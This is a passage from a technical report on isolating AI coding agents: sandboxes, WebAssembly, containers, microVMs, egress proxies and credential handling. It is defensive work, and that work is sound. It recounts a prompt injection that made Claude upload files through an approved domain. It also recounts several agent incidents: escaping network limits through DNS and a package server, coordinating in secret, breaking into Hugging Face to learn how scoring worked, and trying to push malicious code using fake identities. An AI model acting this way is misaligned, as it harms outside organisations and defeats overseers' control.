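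Suppose the formatter's data region runs from address `0x20000000` to `0x2000FFFF`. These addresses are in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits. Every address in the region starts with `2000`. Before each write, the tool inserts two instructions. The first, a bitwise AND with `0x0000FFFF`, sets the first four digits of the target address to zero. The second, a bitwise OR with `0x20000000`, changes them to `2000`.

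| Address the code tries to use | After the AND | After the OR |
|---|---|---|
| `0x20001234` (inside the region) | `0x00001234` | `0x20001234` |
| `0x7F3A1234` (outside the region) | `0x00001234` | `0x20001234` |

Masking leaves a legitimate address unchanged and turns an outside address into one within the region. The bad write may ruin the formatter's own data, but it cannot alter the rest of the program. Masking gives no error message, so the fault shows up later as a wrong result or a crash. Wahbe and colleagues also described a check that compares the address with the region and stops at the faulty instruction. This check is slower than masking but more useful for debugging.

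Hostile code could jump straight to the write instruction and skip the masking. To guard against this, the design reserves a register, a small storage slot in the processor, for masked addresses. Every guarded write must use this register, and only the masking instructions may change it. The register therefore always holds an address inside the region, even if the code skips a mask. The design protects jumps in a similar way. A verifier can scan the finished machine code for violations before it runs, so users have to trust the verifier but not the compiler that inserted the masks.

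Guarding writes and jumps slowed the test programs by about 4% on average. That version left reads unguarded, so untrusted code couldn't change other components' data but could still read it. An AI tool that shares a process with access keys needs guarded reads as well, which slows programs further. The untrusted code must also be unable to make system calls directly. Otherwise it could get the user's files through the kernel without leaving its memory region.

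### WebAssembly

WebAssembly applies similar ideas in a widely used format. Browser makers designed it to run compiled programs from web pages, and developers now use it outside browsers too. They can compile C, Rust and other languages into a WebAssembly module. Each running copy of a module is called an instance.

A WebAssembly instance normally has its own memory, a single array of bytes. Its code refers to positions in this array, never to real addresses in the host process. If the array holds 65,536 bytes and the code tries to read position 70,000, the runtime stops it with an error called a trap. Runtimes can often use the processor's memory protection to detect such accesses without a separate comparison each time. WebAssembly also keeps return addresses, which record where a function should continue after a call, outside the array so that faulty code cannot overwrite them.

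WebAssembly has no instruction for making a system call. A module declares the outside functions it needs, called imports, and the host decides what to supply. A text formatter with no imports can read the text in its memory and return a result, but it cannot open a file or a socket. If it needs a dictionary, the host can supply one function that looks up a word. The list of imports works much like a list of capabilities, and a reviewer can read it before running the module. An import that runs any shell command would let the module get around these limits, however well the memory checks work.

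Programs that need ordinary files can use the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), a standard set of imports. A host can use it to give a module access to one folder and nothing else, but some runtimes enforce this limit better than others. Node's security policy warns that Node's WASI module lacks the full file-system protection that some other runtimes provide. The policy also lists WebAssembly code as trusted.

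A C program compiled to WebAssembly can still overrun its own buffers. The damage stays within the instance's memory, but an attacker who controls that memory may be able to misuse every import the instance has. For example, if a tool has an import for sending email, the attacker could make it send messages its author never intended.

### Agent tools in WebAssembly

IronClaw, a security-focused agent in the study by Pirch and colleagues, runs the tools it calls directly in a WebAssembly runtime. These tools can access only the workspace folder and contact only listed addresses. Four coarse permissions control what they may do, including reading workspace files and calling other tools.

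This protection does not cover tools that IronClaw reaches through a separate Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Permission to call other tools is safe only if those tools meet Lampson's transitivity rule.

Tools can also affect one another through the shared prompt, because one tool's output can influence what the model asks the next tool to do. A memory check cannot stop this. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each call only the data it needs and labelling each piece of text with its source.

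Sandboxes for coding agents seldom rely on WebAssembly. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) compares 22 agent sandboxes, including his own, and only two place the boundary inside a language runtime. Capsule uses WebAssembly, while pctx uses a container and isolates, which are separate instances of the V8 JavaScript engine. Neither gives a coding agent an interactive shell. The list is not exhaustive, but the pattern makes sense because a coding agent needs compilers, Git and package managers, many of which need extra work to run in WebAssembly. A text formatter or a calculator is much easier to port to WebAssembly.

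A builder who chooses WebAssembly still has to trust the runtime to translate each module into machine code correctly. Runtimes remove bounds checks that seem unnecessary, and a mistake in that step can expose the host process. The functions a module imports are also part of the trusted computing base. They run with the host's rights, so they must treat every argument as hostile. For example, a function that checks web addresses against an approved list may approve an unlisted site if it parses the address wrongly. The host also has to limit running time and memory, because memory-safety checks don't stop a tool stuck in an endless loop.

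A bug in the WebAssembly runtime may expose the agent loop and its keys if they are in the same process. Putting the runtime in a separate sandboxed process with no keys adds a second boundary that an attacker has to cross.

The table shows what happens under each form of separation after a memory error, a bug that lets code read or write outside the memory meant for it.

| Unit | What enforces the separation | What it shares with its neighbours | What one memory error exposes |
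|---|---|---|---|
| Module | The language's naming rules, which hostile code can usually bypass | The process, its memory, open files and the account's rights | The whole process and everything its account can reach |
| Package | The package manager's folders and version records, which do not limit running code | The same as a module | The same as a module |
| Process | The kernel and the processor's memory protection | The kernel, and usually the account's files and network access | That process and its rights; an error in the kernel can expose the whole machine |
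| WebAssembly instance | The runtime's memory checks and the host's choice of imports | The host process, processor time and any resource behind an import | The instance's own memory and imports; an error in the runtime can expose the host process |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the processor's support for virtual machines | Physical hardware, simulated devices and any shared folders | One program in the virtual machine, or all of it if the error is in its kernel; an error in the hypervisor can expose the host |

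## Choosing between process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines can all enforce the policy for the invoicing agent. They differ mainly in how much privileged code the agent can send requests to, and so in how many bugs could let it escape. Suppose the agent's test script opens `march.csv`, a file of made-up invoices in the project folder. On Linux, Python's `open` function makes the `openat` system call.

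### A restricted process

A process sandbox runs the script as an ordinary process on the host but first removes some of its rights. Seccomp, one of Linux's two main mechanisms for this, lets a program give the kernel a filter that checks each system call by its number and numeric arguments. The filter can't check a file name, because the script passes only the memory address where the name begins. So it can block `openat` entirely, but it can't let the script open `march.csv` while refusing access to an SSH key.

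With Landlock, a program instead gives the kernel a list of folders and the actions it needs in each. The kernel then applies these limits to the program and everything it starts, and none of them can loosen the limits. When the script opens `march.csv`, the kernel runs the seccomp filter, finds the file and then checks whether a Landlock rule covers it. Neither mechanism requires administrator rights, so a coding agent can use both from an ordinary developer's account.

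macOS has a comparable mechanism called Seatbelt, in which the kernel checks operations against a profile of what the program may do. Prasakis leaves open whether Seatbelt is weaker than a virtual machine, because the answer depends on which attacks one expects.

The host kernel handles the whole request. An exploitable bug in any part of the kernel that the script can still reach may let the script take over the kernel, and with it every file and program on the machine. The Landlock rules don't help at that point, because the kernel enforces them.

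Seccomp reduces this risk by blocking rarely used system calls, where more of the bugs are. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code. But a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, so a filter strict enough to remove most of the kernel's attack surface would probably break some of the compilers and package managers that a coding agent uses.

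### A container

A container is a group of processes that use the host's kernel but have their own view of the machine. The kernel creates this view with namespaces, each of which holds a separate version of one resource, such as the file tree, the process list or the network interfaces. Control groups cap the container's memory and processor time, and container software such as Docker normally adds a seccomp filter.

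When the script opens `march.csv`, the host kernel looks up the name in the container's own file tree. Unless someone has shared the home directory with the container, the SSH keys aren't in that tree. A script that tries to open them gets a "no such file" error, whereas under Landlock it would get "permission denied".

A container still runs on the host kernel, so the kernel has to be free of exploitable bugs. A kernel bug can give the script control of the host and of every other container on it. The container software, which often runs with administrator rights, has to be correct too. A container is therefore not automatically stronger than a carefully restricted process. Its main advantage is the convenience of packaging a program with the libraries and tools it needs.

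A shared kernel can also fail when nobody is attacking it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek trains its models to carry out tasks. One agent crashed the kernel by searching for text in every file it could find, which triggered a bug. Another tried to get around a file restriction and corrupted the file system's records, forcing the file system to shut down. Such failures look like outages rather than break-ins and can affect every container that uses the same kernel.

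DeepSeek limits the damage by running its containers inside virtual machines. Amazon's Lambda service, which runs short programs for many customers, similarly at first gave each customer its own virtual machines and used containers to separate the programs inside them.

### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program called the Sentry, which carries out Linux system calls itself. When the script calls `openat`, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry looks up `march.csv`. To get the contents, the Sentry makes system calls of its own to the host kernel, but it needs far fewer kinds of them than the script might otherwise use.

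The boundary depends on the Sentry and on the part of the host kernel that the Sentry uses. An attacker generally needs a bug in each to reach the host. A bug in the Sentry alone gives the attacker control of the Sentry's process, which has few privileges.

gVisor doesn't need the processor's support for virtual machines, which many rented cloud servers don't offer. It does have to imitate Linux closely enough for real software to run. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, show on the project's website that it can run three different agents, a web browser, a model server and even Docker itself. They had to rewrite the network settings of one bundle of services, because Docker's usual way of assigning names didn't work with gVisor's network code. The demonstration is good evidence of compatibility, but it doesn't test resistance to attack.

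### A microVM

A microVM is a virtual machine with very few simulated devices, which lets it start fast. Agache and colleagues built Firecracker, a widely used example, for Lambda and a related Amazon service. When the script calls `openat` in a microVM, the guest kernel, which runs inside the virtual machine, finds the file and checks permissions without involving the host.

If the file's contents aren't yet in memory, the guest kernel requests a block from its virtual disk by number, not by file name. The request passes to KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and then to the Firecracker process. Firecracker reads the block from a disk image, a file on the host that holds everything on the virtual disk. The developer's SSH keys aren't in the disk image, so the guest can't read them by requesting blocks.

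The isolation boundary depends on the processor, KVM, Firecracker and the host kernel functions that Firecracker uses. As in any virtual machine, the guest kernel isn't part of the trusted computing base. In 2020 Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, including roughly 1,400 for the virtual disk, and KVM had about 120,000.

The control the script gains depends on where the bug is. A bug in the guest kernel gives the script control of its own virtual machine. A bug in Firecracker gives it control of a process confined to a nearly empty folder and 24 permitted system calls, because a wrapper called the jailer restricts Firecracker before the guest starts. A bug in KVM is the most serious, since it can give the script control of the host kernel.

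Firecracker doesn't let the guest open folders on the host. Its designers chose a virtual disk instead to keep the guest away from the host's file-system code, which is large and complex. The supervisor therefore has to copy the project into a disk image and copy the changes back out.

### A full virtual machine

A full virtual machine simulates a complete computer, so it can run Windows or Android as well as Linux. Linux hosts usually do this with QEMU, which works with KVM. The `openat` call takes the same route as in a microVM, but it ends at a much larger program. Agache and colleagues reported that QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code and could simulate over 40 devices, including sound, video and USB.

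A bug in any device enabled in the virtual machine could give the script control of the QEMU process, even if the task never uses that device. QEMU is also harder to confine than Firecracker because it can need up to 270 different system calls.

Many people share a folder between the host and the virtual machine. When a program in the virtual machine opens `march.csv` from such a folder, the guest kernel forwards the request, including the file name, to a program on the host that opens the real file. That host program becomes part of the trusted computing base, and a mistake in how it handles names or links could expose files outside the folder. A microVM with a shared folder has the same weakness.

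### What each arrangement costs

The figures below come from different machines and years, so they support only rough comparisons. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) measured Docker and their own process sandbox on a developer's workstation. *Caging the Agents* (2026) gives figures for gVisor in a healthcare setting. The virtual machine figures come from Agache and colleagues' 2020 tests.

| Arrangement | Start-up time | Extra memory | Slowdown |
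|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process (Wang and Zheng) | About 5 ms | No second kernel | None measurable for Redis, a database |
| Docker container (Wang and Zheng) | Roughly 260 ms | No second kernel | Redis ran at about 76% of its normal speed |
| gVisor (*Caging the Agents*; start-up from Wang and Zheng) | About 200 ms | One Sentry per sandbox | 2 to 5 ms per new network connection, 20% to 40% when reading files in sequence |
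| Firecracker (Agache and colleagues) | Under 125 ms | About 3 MB, plus the guest's memory | About 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000 |
| QEMU (Agache and colleagues) | About twice as long as a pre-configured Firecracker | About 131 MB, plus the guest's memory | Nearly full disk speed for large reads and writes |

Docker's Redis result may be due more to its network setup than to containers themselves. In a separate test with small messages, Docker was as fast as an unrestricted program. In that test, Sandlock added about 35 microseconds to a round trip when its supervisor had to check each message. Firecracker's disk figures are old, and its designers expected to improve them.

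Firecracker's start-up time doesn't seem to have changed much, since *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts it in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The fast start depends on a stripped-down guest kernel. The standard Ubuntu kernel added 900 ms, partly because it checked for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have.

Start-up time matters if the sandbox starts often. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute, each in a new Docker container, spends about 8 seconds of each minute waiting for them to start. With Sandlock, it waits about 0.2 seconds. If the agent keeps one sandbox for its whole session, the difference is negligible. The median microVM on DeepSeek's platform lasted 15.5 minutes, and a 125 ms start-up is about 0.01% of that.

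At scale, memory becomes the bigger overhead. A company running 1,000 agents at once, each in a virtual machine with 512 MB of memory, would allocate about 500 GB in total.

| | Firecracker | QEMU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the guests | 1,000 × 512 MB = 512 GB | 1,000 × 512 MB = 512 GB |
| Memory for the software that runs them | 1,000 × 3 MB = 3 GB | 1,000 × 131 MB = 131 GB |
| Total | 515 GB | 643 GB |

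QEMU needs about 25% more memory here, and with guests of only 128 MB it would need almost twice as much. Startup time isn't a problem, because at the 150 microVMs per second that Agache and colleagues report for one host, all 1,000 agents would be running after about 7 seconds.

This calculation understates the overhead of microVMs because it ignores the memory that guests waste. Each guest may keep its own copy of a file that the host already has in memory, and it doesn't automatically return memory it has stopped using. Huang and colleagues have run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server. At those densities, 1,000 agents would take up less than a third of a server in containers but more than one server in microVMs. DeepSeek uses containers and microVMs for different kinds of tasks, so isolation may not explain the whole difference in density.

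In a test, Huang and colleagues cut the microVMs' peak memory use by 40% by letting them share one copy of common files. But Agache and colleagues recommend against sharing files in public clouds, because one guest can sometimes work out from timing what another has been reading. This kind of accidental leak, called a side channel, matters less to DeepSeek, which uses the platform for its own training, than it would to a cloud provider with many customers.

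### Two designs for developers' own machines

Some people go without a sandbox for reasons other than cost. In an informal survey of 68 coding agent users by Prasakis, 26 (38%) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 never had. Of those 35, 21 had never considered it. The 33 current and former sandbox users complained most often about setting up their tools and logins again, getting network connections to work, and sharing files with the host.

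Prasakis expects the true share of sandbox users to be lower, because his respondents were unusually aware of security. But 7 respondents who said they had "never" used a sandbox said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient, so some may have been using a sandbox without counting it.

Sandlock is designed to have low enough overhead to use for every command. It runs on Linux and needs no administrator rights, container image or virtual machine. Landlock and seccomp enforce rules known in advance, such as which folders a command may read. When a decision depends on what the command is doing, such as which address it is trying to contact, the kernel pauses the system call until a supervisor responds.

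This kind of check is easy to get wrong. If the supervisor reads an address from the command's memory, approves it and lets the call continue, the kernel reads the address again, and another part of the same program may have changed it in the meantime. Sandlock's supervisor avoids this by copying the address once, checking the copy and using that copy to make the connection itself.

Sandlock can also hold file changes until the user accepts them, and it can connect commands with different permissions. For example, one command can read private data without network access and pass its output to a second command that can't open the data folder. Sandlock doesn't check what passes between them, so a compromised first command can still send the second one misleading text.

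Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforced its rules, and it passed all of them. For instance, it blocked reads outside the permitted folders and connections to unlisted addresses. The checks didn't include an attempt to break Sandlock itself. Sandlock isn't designed to protect against kernel bugs, and Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for hostile code from several tenants (customers or users whose data must stay apart). Sandlock won't start on Linux versions older than 6.12.

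SideKernel runs the whole agent in a microVM on a Mac, using Apple's virtualization software and a small Linux guest kernel. One command starts Claude Code in a new microVM and shares the current folder with it. Network ports that the agent opens in the microVM automatically become available on the Mac, and the user can save installed packages for the next session.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 yes-or-no tests based on the complaints in his survey. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12 each. He acknowledges that he both developed SideKernel and ran the tests. The tests measure convenience rather than security, and SideKernel has had no formal security review.

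Some of the convenience weakens the boundary. The agent can change or delete anything in the shared folder, so it could presumably plant a Git hook there, which the invoicing agent's policy forbids. It can also open a port that leads from the Mac to a malicious service. A Linux microVM is unsuitable for testing native Mac applications, so developers who need to do that can use a Seatbelt sandbox or a full macOS virtual machine.

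### Adding a graphics processor

A graphics processor (GPU) makes isolation harder in any of these arrangements. Programs control a GPU through its driver, much of which runs in the kernel. A container with GPU access sends its requests to the host's driver, and a bug there can expose the host even when the seccomp filter is otherwise strict.

The GPU also has its own memory, which on a model server holds the model's weights and users' prompts. The CPU's usual memory protection doesn't cover GPU memory, so if several sandboxes share the GPU, the driver and the hardware have to keep each sandbox's data separate and clear memory before another sandbox uses it. A GPU can also read and write the computer's main memory directly, so the host needs an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which addresses a device can use.

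One option is passthrough, which gives a virtual machine the entire GPU. The guest kernel then runs the driver, so a driver bug exposes only the guest. But other sandboxes can't share the GPU, and the operator has to reset it before assigning it to the next tenant. Code in the guest can also send commands directly to the GPU, so it may be able to exploit flaws in the hardware. Firecracker's original design left out PCI, the connection that GPUs normally use, so passthrough usually requires a virtual machine with broader device support.

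The alternative is mediation, in which software on the host receives the sandbox's GPU requests and passes on the ones it allows. gVisor does this for Nvidia GPUs with a component called nvproxy. Several sandboxes can then share a GPU, but the host's driver still processes their requests, so a driver bug remains dangerous.

DeepSeek uses different isolation methods for different jobs. Its full virtual machines draw graphics through a simplified virtual GPU. For speed tests of GPU programs, it uses containers and an Nvidia feature that gives each test its own isolated part of a GPU. Containers under the same kernel still share a driver, however.

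Most agents don't need direct access to a GPU. In Perot and Chen's setup, only the model server's sandbox has access to the GPUs, and the three agents send prompts to the server over the network. A hostile script in an agent's sandbox would have to take over the model server before it could attack the GPU driver.

### A decision rule

Recent tests support using more isolation than a default container provides. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, advises developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* adds that all the successful escapes relied on known weaknesses, so careful configuration and installing updates promptly would have helped.

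A September 2026 report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. A reader's comment on the post quotes another passage, in which the agent froze a machine running Firecracker but didn't escape. This fits the idea that fewer simulated devices leave fewer bugs to exploit, though one failed attempt doesn't prove that Firecracker is safe.

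The choice depends first on how far the builder trusts the code, then on the number of tenants.

| Situation | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| One tenant, and someone has reviewed the code | Restricted process, or a container if the code needs packaged software |
| One tenant, and an agent writes code while a developer supervises | Restricted process with strict file and network limits |
| One tenant, and the code comes from strangers or the agent reads untrusted text unattended | MicroVM, or gVisor if the server can't run virtual machines; WebAssembly may be enough for a small tool |
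| Several tenants | At least one microVM per tenant, with containers only inside it |
| The task needs Windows, Android or a graphical desktop | Full virtual machine with unused devices removed |
| The model may be able to find and exploit new software flaws | MicroVM on a separate machine that holds nothing else of value |

The table's entry for several tenants follows current practice on hosted agent platforms. *Tide* (2026) describes platforms such as E2B and Amazon's AgentCore, which give every agent its own microVM because one server holds agents from many customers.

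The need for a GPU comes last because untrusted code often no longer needs one once the model server has its own sandbox. If it still does, a full virtual machine with the whole GPU passed through is the safer choice. Mediated sharing is reasonable between sandboxes of the same tenant if that tenant can accept the damage from a driver bug.

The invoicing agent has one tenant and needs no GPU. A restricted process is enough while a developer watches the agent work and trusts the installed packages. If the agent runs overnight and reads bug reports from strangers, it should run in a microVM.

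## Controlling the network, files, credentials and shared services

A microVM with no network, shared files or credentials would contain the invoicing agent well, but the agent could not deliver its fix. *Tracekit Box*, which describes an open-source sandbox for coding agents, lists three things these agents need and the risk of each. An agent needs the network to install packages and call its model, but data can leave over the same connection. It needs credentials, but it can send any key it can read to someone else. It also needs a way to hand back its work, which may include changes to files that nobody reviews.

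Every service the policy permits extends the agent's reach to whatever that service can do. If the agent is allowed to contact a package server that can fetch any web page, the agent may be able to get any web page too. Lampson's transitivity rule therefore applies to every permitted service.

### Data leaving through an approved domain

Anthropic learned from an outsider's report that files could be stolen from Cowork through an approved domain. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved domains, which had to include `api.anthropic.com` because the product can't work without the model. In the reported case, a malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with that key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination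 was approved.

Approving the domain for Anthropic's API had also allowed uploads to anyone's Anthropic account. Anthropic now treats each entry in its list of domains as a grant of capabilities, rather than as a filter on destinations as it had before. It added a proxy that reads traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere.

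Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But the proxy is then on the agent's side of the hypervisor, so an agent that took over the guest kernel could presumably tamper with it. A proxy on the host could also identify where the traffic came from, and the agent couldn't reach it. Cowork's newer cloud version uses an outside proxy.

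### What an egress proxy should check

An egress proxy inspects and filters the traffic leaving a sandbox. It works only if the traffic has no other way out. Many programs read the proxy's address from a setting, but a hostile program can ignore the setting and connect directly. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale that rates sandbox controls from 0 to 4, on which a proxy setting scores only 1 because it depends on the program's cooperation. Tracekit Box's microVM has no network card, so the agent's only connection is a channel to programs on the host.

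For the invoicing agent, the proxy could check three properties of each request.

| Property | Example rule | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Only the company's Git server | Uploads to an attacker's own site | Uploads to an attacker's account on the same server |
| Method and path | Download this repository, push to one branch | Creating public repositories or comments | Data hidden in a permitted request |
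| Account | Only the token that the supervisor attaches | Use of an attacker's key | Anything the token itself allows |

A rule that allows only downloads can still let data out, because the address of a requested page can contain it. The data then ends up in the logs of whoever runs the site.

To check the method or account, the proxy must also read encrypted traffic. On an ordinary HTTPS connection, it can see the server's name but not the request. To read the request, it has to decrypt the traffic using its own certificate, which the programs in the sandbox must trust, and then encrypt it again. Some programs refuse to connect when they detect this. By default, Tracekit Box decrypts only connections to servers for which it holds a credential, but an operator can set it to decrypt connections to every permitted server.

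### Name lookups and calls to the model

Before a program connects to `example.com`, it normally looks up the server's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The lookup can reach a name server run by the domain's owner. Because a name can contain arbitrary text, the lookup can carry data out even if the proxy blocks the later connection. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot this way because the network filter didn't cover DNS.

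Tracekit Box prevents this by looking up names on the host. If a name is not on the approved list, the host looks it up only after a person approves the connection.

An approved domain name can also lead to a forbidden address. On a rented cloud server, one internal address often provides login credentials to any program that requests them. An attacker can point an ordinary-looking name at that address, or change where the name points after the proxy has checked it. Tracekit Box therefore looks the name up once, refuses internal addresses, and connects to the address it checked.

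Builders easily overlook the connection to the model. Some model providers offer web search or page retrieval, so an agent that may contact only its model can ask the provider to fetch a page for it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) says agents did this in a test of nine leading models, after getting past one of the sandbox's other controls. It doesn't cite a published study of the test, but the risk follows from how these services work. A proxy can remove the search and retrieval features from each request, or send model calls to a server that lacks them. The invoicing agent's generated code doesn't have this problem because it never contacts the model.

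### Inserting credentials at the proxy

Like the Git proxy described earlier, Tracekit Box keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox. An agent that needs a GitHub token, for example, gets a placeholder instead.

1. The operator gives the token to the program on the host and names the one server and the one request header in which it may appear.
2. Inside the microVM, the agent finds a placeholder, `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 hexadecimal digits.
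3. The agent sends its request to GitHub with the placeholder where the token would normally go.
4. The proxy checks the server and the header, then replaces the placeholder with the token.
5. Before passing GitHub's reply to the agent, the proxy removes any copy of the token from it.

If the agent puts the placeholder in a different header, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. The placeholder can get out over encrypted connections that the proxy doesn't read, but the recipient can't use it.

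The system passed all 13 of its developer's scripted end-to-end checks, including one for each of those two uses of the placeholder. Nobody has yet put a capable agent in the sandbox and told it to escape. The developer also fed large numbers of malformed inputs to the code and found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy. The most serious could have sent the real token to another site while the log named only the approved one. The developer fixed all nine, but a program that handles every secret needs this kind of testing.

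NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists network limits as mandatory but credential insertion only as recommended. That ranking makes sense if the network limits stop data from leaving, but Anthropic's case shows that data can leave through a permitted domain. A key can leave the same way, so agents that read text from untrusted sources should probably never hold real keys.

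Insertion prevents theft of the token, but the agent can still misuse it by doing anything at GitHub that the token allows while the job runs. The operator should therefore issue a token that covers only the task and expires soon after it.

### Sharing files

Cowork's sharing modes, including read-only and no-delete, work only if the host program correctly decides whether a file is inside the shared folder. Symbolic links make that harder. Suppose the agent may read `/work/invoices` and asks for `/work/invoices/old/notes.txt`. The path appears to be inside the shared folder, but if `old` is a link to the user's home directory, the file is actually there. Anthropic warns that the host program has to follow links before it checks the path. It should then open the exact file it checked, because the agent might change the link after the check.

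Some files need protection even inside the shared folder. NVIDIA's mandatory controls include blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are, as the invoicing policy does for Git hooks. Blocking the agent's writes doesn't help if the files came from an untrusted source. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a downloaded project run code through Claude Code before the user had said whether to trust the folder. The fix was to ignore the project's settings until the user answers.

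Tracekit Box gives the microVM a copy of the project instead of sharing a folder with it. The copy leaves out the Git data and any credential files the tool recognises. The agent's changes come back as a patch, a list of edits to each file. A checking program outside the sandbox has to approve every file in the patch before the host writes any of them. Changes to sensitive files, such as the build server's instructions, also need the operator's explicit permission. If writing fails halfway, the tool reports which files it changed but doesn't restore them.

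### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents in these tests worked in separate containers with no direct internet access. They installed software from Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's research network that they were allowed to use, and many of them logged in to it with the same credential. Artifactory could also store files that other agents could read and make requests to the internet.

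On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. Their ordinary credential let them write files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory.

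OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the break-in.

- *Late May*: an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- *27 June*: a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
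- *5 July*: after the agents' traffic had overloaded Artifactory, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know how significant the messages were.

On 8 July, agents used another previously unknown flaw to reach the internet through the rebuilt server. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, partly with credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

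METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents worked together that July. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the records at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. To use the July message board, agents needed only the permissions for installing packages. As METR understands it, Artifactory isn't designed to stop its users from communicating. METR used AI agents for much of the analysis and says they are often unreliable, so the finer details are less certain than the overall picture.

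Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

One agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked its attempt to reach the internet. It then got around this block through Artifactory, a service it was permitted to use.

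TechRadar's article argues that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome. OpenAI could indeed have avoided using a shared credential. But the package server would also have to be properly configured, and no setting reliably protects against an unknown flaw.

To address this, OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines without direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached web service that some tasks need. Two independent layers of network controls surround that code. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. But cutting off the internet alone would not have stopped the messages, because they never had to leave OpenAI's network.

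### Access that nobody had to break

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem in the same month, when it ran seven models through 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the providers' misuse filters. OpenAI's own account confirms that the access was intentional.

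In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, mostly in one long series by a single agent, so these were not 19 independent failures. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

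None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox, so a stronger hypervisor would have made no difference. The testers gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, but that access also let them post to public websites. A proxy that allowed only downloads from a few software sites would have served the stated purpose and blocked most of what went wrong. But it might have made the test less realistic, since real attackers can use the whole internet.

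AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July. The institute is now adding finer network controls to these tests, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

### Green's argument about shared channels

One of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had done much the same with a package server. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, draws on the OpenAI case to question whether sandboxes are enough. He is worried about a worm, an attack that spreads by itself from one victim to the next.

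Willison (2026) quotes the central passage. To spread between agents, a worm's text must take over the agent that reads it and get that agent to pass the text on. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, but they left one another instructions in a shared package cache, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Personal agents have similar shared channels in email, chat and documents. If a hijacked agent's message can hijack the next agent, the worm can spread through these permitted channels without breaking out of any sandbox.

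Anthropic came across this risk by accident. After the phishing exercise described earlier, its staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

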